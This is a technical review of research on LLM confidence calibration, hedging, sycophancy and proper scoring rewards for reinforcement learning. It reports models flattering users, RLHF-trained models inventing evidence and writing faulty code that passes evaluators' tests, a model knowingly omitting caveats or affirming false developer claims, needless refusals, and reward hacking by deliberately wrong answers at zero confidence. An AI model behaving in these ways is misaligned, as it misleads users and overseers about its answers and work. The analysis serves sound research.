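If users rarely see a numerical confidence estimate, the next best thing is a hedge that the model uses consistently. A model might say "perhaps" where a person would say "almost certainly", but users could still learn what the word means if it always marked the same level of confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested for this consistency, a weaker requirement than matching human usage, on 11 datasets and 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

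Each model was told to answer briefly and to use at most one hedging phrase per sentence when uncertain. The model's internal confidence in a sentence was estimated by sampling further answers to the same question and having another model judge whether each one contradicted the sentence. If 3 of 10 further answers contradict a sentence, the confidence is 0.7. Averaging this over all sentences that contain "I think" gives the model's average confidence when it uses that phrase on that dataset. Sentences with no hedge were a separate category.

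Within a dataset, the phrases matched fairly consistent levels of confidence. When Liu and Cohan used the averages from one part of a dataset to predict confidence on another part, the typical error was between 0.08 and 0.16. When they applied the averages to a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more consistent across datasets than small ones, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano both had an error of 0.26.

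The phrases also differed little in average confidence. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the spread of these averages was only 8% of their mean, although the model's confidence in individual answers generally ranged from 0 to 1. If the mean were 0.80, a typical phrase's average would be about 0.06 above or below it. A user would therefore learn very little about the model's confidence from whether it wrote "probably" or "I believe".

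Most models seemed to order their phrases consistently across datasets, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. The table gives the rank correlation between datasets, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Model | Error within a dataset | Error on a different dataset | Agreement on order, with unhedged sentences | Agreement on order, hedges only |
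|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

For most of these models, the presence of a hedge is more informative than its wording. The preference models' tendency to penalise hedges is therefore more damaging, because it discourages the one distinction that works reasonably well, between hedging and not hedging.

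Liu and Cohan also tried a prompt that told models they were good at sensing their own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that such a prompt brings hedging closer to how people interpret it. In Liu and Cohan's tests, it pushed the phrases even closer together, with the spread for Llama 3.1 8B falling from 29% of the mean to 13%.

The prompt asked for hedges, so the results don't show how often models hedge in ordinary conversation. Confidence was measured by agreement between repeated answers, not by accuracy, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time counts as fully confident, and stating that answer without a hedge counts as faithful wording. The average confidence attached to phrases tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, with correlations above 0.6 for several models, but that partly reflects how hard each dataset was.

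### How sycophancy entered the picture

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. It matters for calibration because a sycophantic model's answer, and how sure it sounds, may depend on what the user appears to believe.

The standard early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Accuracy fell by up to 27 percentage points when a user suggested a wrong answer. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and changed their answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

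Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause of sycophancy in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They had GPT-4 label about 15,000 pairs of answers for features such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's stated beliefs, and fitted a model that predicted from these labels which answer raters preferred. Agreement with the user was among the most predictive features, raising an answer's chance of being preferred by up to about 6 percentage points with the other features held equal. Truthfulness also helped. A language model therefore gains most from agreement where raters can't tell what is true.

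When a user stated a misconception, the preference model behind Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a fuller correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher about 45% of the time. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, and only some forms of sycophancy grew during it, so preference training is one of several sources of the behaviour.

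In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train models on questions about long passages and on programming problems, then gave human evaluators three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. Evaluators accepted wrong answers more often than before the training, by 24.1 percentage points on the passage questions and 18.3 on the programs. The trained models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

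This differs from agreeing with a user, because the evaluators had not proposed an answer. Both behaviours arise because judges can't check enough, but this one is closer to overconfidence than to flattery. It also suggests that more comparisons of the same quality wouldn't help, since the extra labels would contain the same mistakes.

The best-known case of sycophancy in a product began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in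 check.

OpenAI's routine tests and a trial with a small share of users had produced good results. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and it released the model. OpenAI's explanation is plausible and fits what Sharma and colleagues found in preference data. However, OpenAI presented it as an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

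### What a user's suggestion does to accuracy and confidence

These studies measured whether models change their answers under pressure. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) also examined whether a model's confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones after that pressure.

The study used two tasks. The first was answering 3,900 difficult questions on reasoning and academic subjects. The second was forecasting how each of 800 conversations would end from its first part, for example whether a negotiation would lead to a deal. The uncertainty in a forecast comes from chance as well as ignorance, since even someone who understood the first part perfectly couldn't be sure of the ending. In both tasks, a simulated user offered an answer, such as "I think the answer is x, but I'm curious to hear your thoughts".

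| Task and model | Change in accuracy when every suggestion is wrong (points) | Change when every suggestion is right (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting: Llama 3.1 8B | −45.4 | +31.2 |
| Forecasting: Mistral 7B | −39.2 | +41.8 |
| Forecasting: Mixtral 8x22B | −38.5 | +28.9 |
| Forecasting: Qwen2 72B | −21.0 | +18.0 |
| Questions: Llama 3.1 8B | −16.4 | +19.9 |
| Questions: Mixtral 8x22B | −6.8 | +30.1 |
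| Questions: Gemma 2 9B | −19.7 | +30.2 |

Models followed users' suggestions much more readily in forecasting than on questions with a fixed answer. Wrong suggestions lowered Mixtral's score by 38.5 points in forecasting but only 6.8 in question answering, where right ones raised it by 30.1. Following a user isn't always a fault, and Mixtral evidently compared suggestions with its learned knowledge on factual questions, though it did little of this in forecasting.

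The researchers also varied how sure the user sounded, by adding "I am about 20% sure I am correct" or the same sentence with 80%. The models barely discounted suggestions that the user thought were probably wrong, though a sensible listener would largely discount them. With wrong suggestions in forecasting, Qwen2's loss was 20.2 points when the user claimed 80% confidence and 17.4 when the user claimed 20%. On factual questions, the loss was 2 to 3 points smaller at the lower confidence.

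To study the model's own confidence, Sicilia and colleagues took either a rating that the model stated or the probability of its answer's tokens, and converted it into a chance of being right. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits a curve to a small batch of checked answers:

log[P / (1 − P)] = αZ + β.

Z is the raw confidence, P is the converted probability, and α and β are fitted numbers. Surprisingly, Brier scores were usually better when users made suggestions. In forecasting, the score for stated ratings improved by 0.076 when every suggestion was wrong and by 0.123 when every suggestion was right.

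The paper concludes that uncertainty estimates are generally robust to suggestions, but part of the improvement probably arises because the suggestions made outcomes easier to predict overall. A forecaster who knows only a model's average accuracy a, and always states it, gets a Brier score of a(1 − a), where lower is better. That is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.09 at 10%. Always-wrong suggestions push accuracy down and always-right ones push it up, and both make the outcome easier to predict without any insight into particular answers. The researchers refitted the curve for each mix of suggestions, so it could account for how reliable the users were. When a quarter or three-quarters of the suggestions were right, which is closer to real use, the gains in forecasting shrank to between 0.015 and 0.037.

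The Brier skill score is a better guide, as it measures the improvement over always stating the average accuracy. In forecasting, ordinary Platt scaling scored about 1% or below across the whole range of users, so the models' confidence was almost no help in identifying which forecasts were right.

Sicilia and colleagues proposed a fix called SyRoUP, which lets the curve depend on the user's behaviour:

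log[P / (1 − P)] = αZ + β + γ₁·u + Z(γ₂·u).

The vector u records whether the user made a suggestion and how sure the user claimed to be, so each kind of user gets a separate baseline and slope. For users whose confidence matched their accuracy, the method raised the skill score of token probabilities in forecasting from −0.6% to 5.0%. For users whose confidence was uninformative, the score did not reliably improve, and with stated ratings it fell from 0.9% to 0.1%. The method corrects the probability after the fact and leaves the answer as sycophantic as before.

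People can't easily spot sycophantic explanations. Annotators read Qwen2's explanations and rated how likely each was to change their minds. They didn't know that a user's wrong suggestion had prompted half of the explanations, and they found these about as convincing as the rest. Only 1.5% of the explanations mentioned the user's suggestion. Showing the model's stated confidence seemed to make annotators more sceptical of the sycophantic explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant.

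The simulated users are simple and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so these losses may be larger or smaller in current systems. The difference between tasks is more likely to last, because a model would plausibly rely more on the user when it has less other information.

Sahoo (2026) ran a more direct test in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, training Qwen3-8B to be sycophantic to see whether its calibration would suffer. The reward was +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, with up to 0.5 more for confident wording. After 750 steps of GRPO, Sahoo tested the model on 1,000 MMLU questions and compared it with the original model and with a version trained by imitation on correct answers.

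Sahoo's title overstates the result. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the imitation version and 0.103 for the sycophantic one. The rise of 0.006 over the original had a p-value of 0.38, so chance alone would often produce a difference this large. The 95% intervals ran from 0.075 to 0.126 for the original and from 0.082 to 0.135 for the sycophantic model. Sahoo acknowledges that the effect isn't significant and uses "collapse" for the state the trend points towards.

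Sahoo also argues that the damage remains after correction. After a rescaling fitted on 200 questions, the sycophantic model's ECE was 0.042 and the imitation version's was 0.037. But the untouched original model's ECE was 0.060, worse than both, so the comparison is not evidence that sycophancy caused the remaining error.

The experiment doesn't show that sycophancy is harmless to calibration either. The intervals are far too wide to rule out a modest effect, and the training may have been too weak, since Qwen3-8B corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts before training began. Sahoo also measured confidence from the probabilities of the letters A to D on ordinary exam questions, whereas the reward acted on what the model wrote in reply to someone who was wrong. The study didn't measure the model's stated confidence in that situation, which is what was most likely to have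 changed.

### Useful hedges and needless ones

A model can also fail by expressing doubt about everything. Counting hedges won't reveal this, because the same number of hedges can be very informative or useless. Suppose four models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right, and a user checks every hedged answer.

| Hedging habit | Answers hedged | Right when hedged | Right when not hedged | Errors the user catches |
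|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges mostly where it is wrong | 30 | 33% | 86% | 20 of 30 |
| Hedges at random | 30 | 70% | 70% | 9 of 30 |
| Hedges everything | 100 | 70% | none unhedged | 30 of 30, after 100 checks |
| Never hedges | 0 | none hedged | 70% | 0 of 30 |

The top two models hedge equally often, but the user of the top one catches more than twice as many errors for the same effort. The model that hedges every answer saves the user no work, and may be worse than giving no warnings, since people learn to ignore constant warnings. A researcher has to know which answers were right to tell these models apart.

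Few measurements of excessive hedging meet that standard. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 essays by recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 150 by human writers. It distinguished "performed hesitancy", such as remarks on how complex a subject is, from markers that tie a claim to evidence or limit its scope. The models' essays contained twice as much performed hesitancy as the human ones.

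The comparison is unfair to the models, however, because Bakhshi's prompts told them to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, while the human writers had no such instruction. The essays also argue for positions on subjects like ethics and technology policy, where nobody can mark a hedge as right or wrong. The result shows that models can sound uncertain when asked to, but it is little evidence of how often they do so unprompted.

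Anthropic reported large improvements in hallucination and sycophancy from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, but named "wet blanket" responses as an exception. It defines these elsewhere as responses with an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone. Mythos 5.1 was similarly less sycophantic than earlier models but showed more wet blanket behaviour than Mythos 5. Training against sycophancy may make models more discouraging, though two cases from one developer could be a coincidence.

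Needless refusals appear uncommon in the newest models, at least on developers' own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra avoided such refusals better than GPT-5.6 Sol and handled unsafe requests more safely. But in coding tests related to cybersecurity, Sonnet 5 refused more legitimate requests than its predecessor, though it also refused malicious ones much more reliably.

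Tests for refusals and moralising don't measure needless doubt about facts. A refusal to explain a chemical reaction usually reflects a judgement about harm, and a moralising tone has nothing to do with whether a claim is true. Anthropic scores "evasiveness on controversial topics", which includes overly hedged answers, but the score covers social and political questions and doesn't compare the hedging with the model's chance of being right.

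### Overconfidence, hedging and sycophancy in one model

A model can easily be overconfident in some answers and hedge too much in others, so training that reduces one fault need not increase the other. Only within a single answer do the two exclude each other, since stated confidence can't be both too high and too low. Sycophancy doesn't fit on a scale from overconfidence to hedging, because it concerns how answers change with the user.

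A sycophantic model can look perfectly calibrated if its overconfidence with some users cancels out its underconfidence with others. Suppose a model always states 80% confidence. It is right 90% of the time when users suggest a right answer, and 50% of the time when they suggest a wrong one. If three-quarters of suggestions are right, its overall accuracy is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50%, or 80%, so its expected calibration error is zero. But it is overconfident by 30 percentage points when users suggest a wrong answer, which is when they most need correcting. To detect this, a test has to measure calibration separately for right and wrong suggestions.

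Sycophancy can also make a model either overconfident or too doubtful. It may repeat a user's mistake without hedging, or give a correct answer and then apologise when challenged, as the models tested by Sharma and colleagues did. Preference training could encourage both, since raters tend to dislike hedges and like agreement. Which effect is stronger would depend on whether the user has already taken a position.

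Anthropic found several of these tendencies in Mythos 5.1. Its audit used another Claude model to stage about 4,100 test sessions, which a judge model scored. Mythos 5.1 gave less unprompted praise and agreement than earlier models. On factual questions asked without any pressure, it abstained less and made more errors. It was also less honest than other recent Claude models on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. The drop came from cases in which a system prompt (instructions a developer gives before the conversation) steered the model towards a false claim, such as a faked moon landing. In its written reasoning, the model identified the claim as false but judged the request to be low-harm. So a model can become less deferential to users but more deferential to developers, and a single sycophancy score would not show the difference.

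Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, mostly on conversations that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning. In some of them, the activity indicated that a caveat was important, but the model left it out of its answer. This fault can't be detected from the answer's wording alone. Because of how the conversations were selected, they don't show how common it is. When it occurs, the model has the relevant knowledge but fails to report it, and a better reward has some chance of fixing that.

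Results depend on the topic as well as the pressure on the model. The same Llama model lost 45 points when given wrong suggestions about unfinished conversations and 16 on factual questions, and Sonnet 5 became less prone to hallucination and flattery but refused more legitimate cybersecurity work. A developer who averages over topics could conclude that a model hedges about the right amount even though it hedges too much on sensitive subjects and too little on obscure facts. Existing tests mostly examine one fault at a time. Sicilia and colleagues came closest to a joint test by recording accuracy and stated confidence with and without a user's suggestion, but they didn't count hedges. Nobody has reported the same measurements for current models.

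## Which rewards make honest confidence the best policy

A model may leave out a caveat it could have given because it had no reward for including it. The simplest reward, one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, even encourages bluffing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) made this argument about the tests developers use to compare models, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

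### Why guessing beats abstaining

Suppose a model has probability p of being right. If right answers score 1 and both wrong answers and abstentions score 0, answering scores p on average, so it is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Even a model with no information about a stranger's birthday should name a date, because a random guess scores 1/365 of a point on average.

Kalai and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the model is also unsure what the grader will accept. If the list of plausible answers is finite and at least one is right, their probabilities of being right add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a positive probability and beats abstaining.

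The scoring rule can change which model ranks first. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A leaderboard that counts only right answers puts o4-mini first, although o4-mini made 3.7 times as many errors. Subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage right puts GPT-5-mini first, with −5 against −56. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no real credit for abstaining, while the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit.

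Their main concern is that developers choose models and methods by these scores. The same arithmetic also applies to training in which a model's answers are checked and the score is the reward.

### A penalty that sets the risk threshold

The usual remedy is to charge for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention still scores 0, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive when p > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a risk threshold t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

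L = t/(1 − t).

With this penalty, the expected score for answering is (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive when p is above the threshold t and negative when p is below it. For a model that is 60% sure, the expected score works out as follows.

| Risk threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
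| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 version misprints the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

A developer can get the same incentives without negative scores by giving 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

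Penalties for errors are an old idea, which Kalai and colleagues credit partly to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on recognition systems that can reject an input. They propose stating the penalty in the question. The right confidence threshold for answering, t, depends on the stakes, since a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. If the test doesn't state a threshold, a cautious model and a bold one will each score best under some penalties. If the test states one, a single model can be best at every threshold by abstaining exactly when its probability of being right is below t. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls this behavioural calibration.

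With a single threshold, users still learn little about how confident the model is. At t = 0.75, the model answers whether it is 76% or 99% sure, and the user can't tell which. Training a model to report its confidence honestly requires a reward that depends on the confidence it states.

### Proper scoring rules

Let q be the stated confidence, and let a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A scoring rule S(q, a) assigns a penalty to each pair of values. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is p can't lower the expected penalty by stating anything other than p. The rule is strictly proper if stating anything else raises the expected penalty.

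The Brier score, (q − a)², is strictly proper. Its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), which reflects how uncertain the outcome is. The other term, (q − p)², is zero only when q = p. A model that is 60% sure but reports 90% therefore adds 0.3², or 0.09, to its expected penalty.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The slope of the expected penalty is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is negative when q is below p, zero when q = p and positive when q is above p.

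Strictly proper rules all favour honesty, but they can rank forecasters differently. When Dimitriadis and colleagues compared solar flare forecasts, the ASSA system had a better Brier score than the MCSTAT system, 0.184 against 0.193. But ASSA's logarithmic penalty was infinite, because at least once it had given zero probability to an outcome that occurred.

### From risk thresholds to the Brier score

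*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) connects scoring rules to the threshold penalty. The model gives an answer and states its confidence q without being told a threshold t. The training program calculates the score the model would have received at every possible t, counting the answer if q is at least t and treating it as an abstention otherwise. The reward is the average of these scores.

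Wu and colleagues first rescale the scores, because the penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t), grows without limit as t approaches 1. A right answer now scores 1, an abstention 2t − 1 and a wrong answer −1. If the model has probability p of being right, answering scores 2p − 1 on average. This exceeds 2t − 1 exactly when p > t, so the threshold for answering is still t.

Now let t be spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The answer counts at thresholds from 0 to q, and the model abstains at thresholds from q to 1. The average rewards are

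right answer: ∫₀^q 1 dt + ∫_q^1 (2t − 1) dt = q + (q − q²) = 2q − q²,

wrong answer: ∫₀^q (−1) dt + ∫_q^1 (2t − 1) dt = −q + (q − q²) = −q².

A single formula, 2qa − q², covers both cases. Since a is either 0 or 1, a² equals a, and therefore

2qa − q² = a − (q − a)².

The reward is one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier score of the model's stated confidence. A model that states 60% confidence receives 0.84 if it is right and −0.36 if it is wrong.

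The derivation formally links risk tolerance to calibration. A model that doesn't know how much risk its users will accept does best by stating its true probability, and each user can then apply their own threshold.

The same reasoning works for other distributions of thresholds. Let u(t) be the density of thresholds at t. Raising q slightly only affects thresholds right at q, where it replaces an abstention worth 2q − 1 with an answer worth 2p − 1 on average. The expected reward therefore changes at the rate

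2u(q)(p − q).

This is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so honesty is the unique best policy as long as the density is positive everywhere. If all the thresholds have the same value, the rule is still proper but not strictly proper, because the reward depends only on which side of the threshold q falls.

The distribution determines how much expected reward a model loses through each kind of dishonesty. The table shows these losses for a model that is 60% sure.

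| Density of thresholds | Loss from claiming 80% | Loss from claiming 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, u(t) = 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| More high thresholds, u(t) = 2t | 0.059 | 0.037 |
| More low thresholds, u(t) = 2(1 − t) | 0.021 | 0.043 |

Whenever the density falls as t rises, overclaiming by a given amount is penalised less than underclaiming by the same amount. A developer who worries mostly about overconfidence should therefore put more weight on high thresholds, although *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) recommends the opposite, associating low thresholds with overconfident predictions of success.

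Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, agree with the calculation here. They order a family of rewards by how heavily each penalises overclaiming, and report that the trained models' errors tend to follow that order. Every reward in the family apart from plain correctness has the same ideal policy, so the differences probably arise because real models fall short of it. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) gives a reason to weight errors unequally in medicine. It argues that a score for clinical risk predictions should reflect what is known about the relative harms of different errors, which a uniform density does not do.

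If the density over thresholds t is proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), with a cut-off near 0 and 1, the result is correctness plus a scaled logarithmic score. This density puts much more weight on extreme thresholds, so it would suit an application in which the difference between 99% and 99.9% matters a lot.

Rescaling also affects the result. Averaging the original scores of 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t) uniformly gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues call this the Brier-log hybrid, and it lies at the underconfident end of their range. Wu and colleagues get the Brier score only because their rescaling shrinks the stakes at high thresholds. A uniform average over thresholds is therefore not neutral until someone decides how much a mistake at each threshold should count.

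Dimitriadis and colleagues cite a 1989 result by Schervish that, under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no outcomes is a weighted average of threshold penalties. Anyone who trains with a proper scoring rule therefore implicitly chooses how much each level of risk tolerance matters. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the weighted-average idea to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966.

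### Rewarding honesty and effort together

A scoring rule alone gives a model no reason to answer correctly. A model that replies "banana" to every question about history and states 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score. Damani and colleagues proved that adding a correctness reward solves this problem. Their reward is the one Wu and colleagues derived from thresholds, a − (q − a)², and their theorem has two parts:

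- For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is right.
- Among answers with honest confidence, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be right.

The proof covers any reward of the form λa − S(q, a), where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, λ is the number of points for a right answer, q is the model's stated confidence, and S is the scoring rule's penalty. If a given answer has probability p of being right, the correctness term λa averages λp, whatever confidence the model states. Only the penalty depends on q, and a strictly proper scoring rule has its lowest expected penalty at q = p, so the expected reward for that answer is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is right.

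For the claim about correctness, let W(p) be the expected reward for an answer with probability p and honest confidence:

W(p) = λp − pS(p, 1) − (1 − p)S(p, 0).

With the Brier score and λ = 1, an honest answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p), or p². This always rises with p, from 0.36 at 60% to 0.64 at 80%, so answers that are more likely to be correct earn more on average.

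For other scoring rules, the question is whether W rises with p. Its slope is

W′(p) = λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)].

Honest confidence already minimises the expected penalty, so a small change in the stated confidence has no first-order effect and the terms that come from it cancel out. (The last line of the proof in the paper omits λ and a minus sign, but the stated condition is correct.) W therefore never falls if S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) is at most λ for every p. The scoring rule may penalise a right answer more than a wrong one at the same low stated confidence, but by no more than the reward for correctness. For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1.

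If a developer doubles the weight on the Brier score from 1 to 2 to emphasise calibration, an answer with probability p of being correct, stated with honest confidence, has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p). At 40% that is −0.08, so the model would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and state 0% confidence, which scores 0. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and show that the Brier version is safe only up to a weight of 1.

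Tan and colleagues also give an exact test for a broader class of rewards, whose bonus for being right can depend on the stated confidence. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. If the reward is proper, f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, so the gap f(q) − g(q) is smallest when q is near 0. Since the slope of W is f(p) − g(p), the model always has an incentive to be right if f is at least as large as g near zero confidence. They prove that every reward that passes this test is an average of threshold rewards, possibly with one constant added for right answers and another, no larger, added for wrong ones. The rewards used by Damani and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues therefore belong to the same family.

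All these results have two limits. An answer to a factual question is either right or wrong, so the probability p reflects what the model can work out. The theorems also identify the policy with the highest reward but don't show that training will find it.

### Why the logarithmic score fails

The logarithmic score is strictly proper, so it might seem an equally good choice. Added to correctness, it gives 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. A model that is honestly 60% sure can expect

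0.6 × (1 + ln 0.6) + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = 0.293 − 0.367 ≈ −0.07.

If the model instead gives a deliberately wrong answer and states 0% confidence, its reward is ln 1 = 0, which is higher than the reward for an honest attempt.

| Probability of being right | Correctness minus Brier score | Correctness minus twice the Brier score | Correctness plus logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
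| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the logarithmic version, an honest attempt beats sabotage only when the chance of being correct is above about 65%. Larger bonuses for correctness lower that threshold but can't bring it to zero, because the difference S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) = ln[(1 − p)/p] grows without limit as p approaches 0 and eventually exceeds any fixed λ.

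Damani and colleagues saw this collapse in a toy task designed to keep the model uncertain, where the model trained with the logarithmic reward almost always gave an invalid answer at 0% confidence. Training with the same reward on HotpotQA did not cause the collapse. The incentive is still a flaw, but a model has to discover the strategy before it can exploit it. Tan and colleagues report that models do exploit it selectively on some practical datasets.

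Limiting the range of confidence removes the incentive to give deliberately wrong answers at minimum confidence. The logarithmic reward of Wu and colleagues treats any confidence below a small value ε as ε and any above 1 − ε as 1 − ε. This reward equals correctness plus the logarithmic score divided by ln[(1 − ε)/ε], plus a constant. With ε at 1%, the score's weight is about 0.22, just small enough to satisfy the condition in Damani and colleagues' proof. An answer with an honest confidence of 60% then has an expected reward of about 0.46, compared with 0 for a deliberately wrong answer at minimum confidence.

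An unlimited penalty is not always harmful, though. The Brier-log hybrid's penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as stated confidence approaches 100%, yet the hybrid still rewards effort at every level. An unlimited penalty for being right at very low confidence is dangerous, because a model can avoid it by making sure its answer is wrong.

### Why straight-line rewards fail

A developer might prefer a simpler reward, such as one point minus the absolute gap between confidence and outcome. This gives a model the wrong incentive even though it sounds like a reward for calibration. The expected gap is

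p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p).

If a model states confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being right, the expected gap between its confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. This is a straight line in q, so the gap is smallest at 100% confidence when p is above one half and at 0% when p is below it. A model that is 60% sure has an expected gap of 0.48 if it states 60% and 0.40 if it claims 100%.

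The same is true of every reward that is linear in stated confidence, q. Suppose confidence adds βq to the reward for a right answer and δq to the reward for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected contribution is q[pβ + (1 − p)δ]. The bracketed term doesn't depend on q, so the model maximises its expected reward by stating 100% when that term is positive and 0% when it is negative. When it is zero, every stated confidence earns the same expected reward. Adding a reward for correctness doesn't change this, because it doesn't depend on q either.

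Tan and colleagues point out that a method published by Ma and colleagues is not proper because it uses an absolute difference. The objection may be weaker here because the method compares confidence with a smoothed measure of accuracy. Absolute error is lowest at the median of the target. The median of a single right-or-wrong outcome is 0 or 1, but the share of right answers among many attempts usually has a median close to the probability of a right answer.

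Audits of preference models can miss the problem with linear rewards. If hedged answers state 60% confidence, a reward based on absolute error passes the ordering test that Fein and colleagues used, but a model trained on that reward would never state 60%.

If a model can only answer directly or hedge, the gaps between scores imply a risk threshold. Suppose a hedge lowers the score of a right answer by b and raises the score of a wrong one by d. If the answer has probability p of being right, hedging raises the expected score when (1 − p)d > pb, or p < d/(b + d). If b is 1 and d is 3, the model should hedge when p is below 75%. If a hedge also lowers the score of wrong answers, as it mostly did in the preference models that Fein and colleagues tested, hedging lowers the expected score at every p.

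### How the training algorithm can undo a proper reward

The training algorithm can also undo the effect of a proper reward. Standard versions of GRPO subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divide the result by the group's standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that this division pushes models towards overconfidence when they predict chance outcomes, and that removing it makes the training signal approximately unbiased.

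Suppose every answer in a group forecasts the same event, which has an 80% chance of happening, and all the stated confidences are close to 80%. Under the Brier score, a small increase in confidence gains about 0.4 per unit of confidence if the event happens and loses about 1.6 if it doesn't. These cancel on average, since 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.2 × 1.6, so the model stays at 80%.

But the rewards in a group are also four times as spread out when the event doesn't happen. Dividing by the spread makes the upward and downward pushes the same size. The upward push has a probability of 0.8 and the downward push only 0.2, so the model's confidence drifts towards 100%, as it would if it were scored by absolute error instead of the Brier score.

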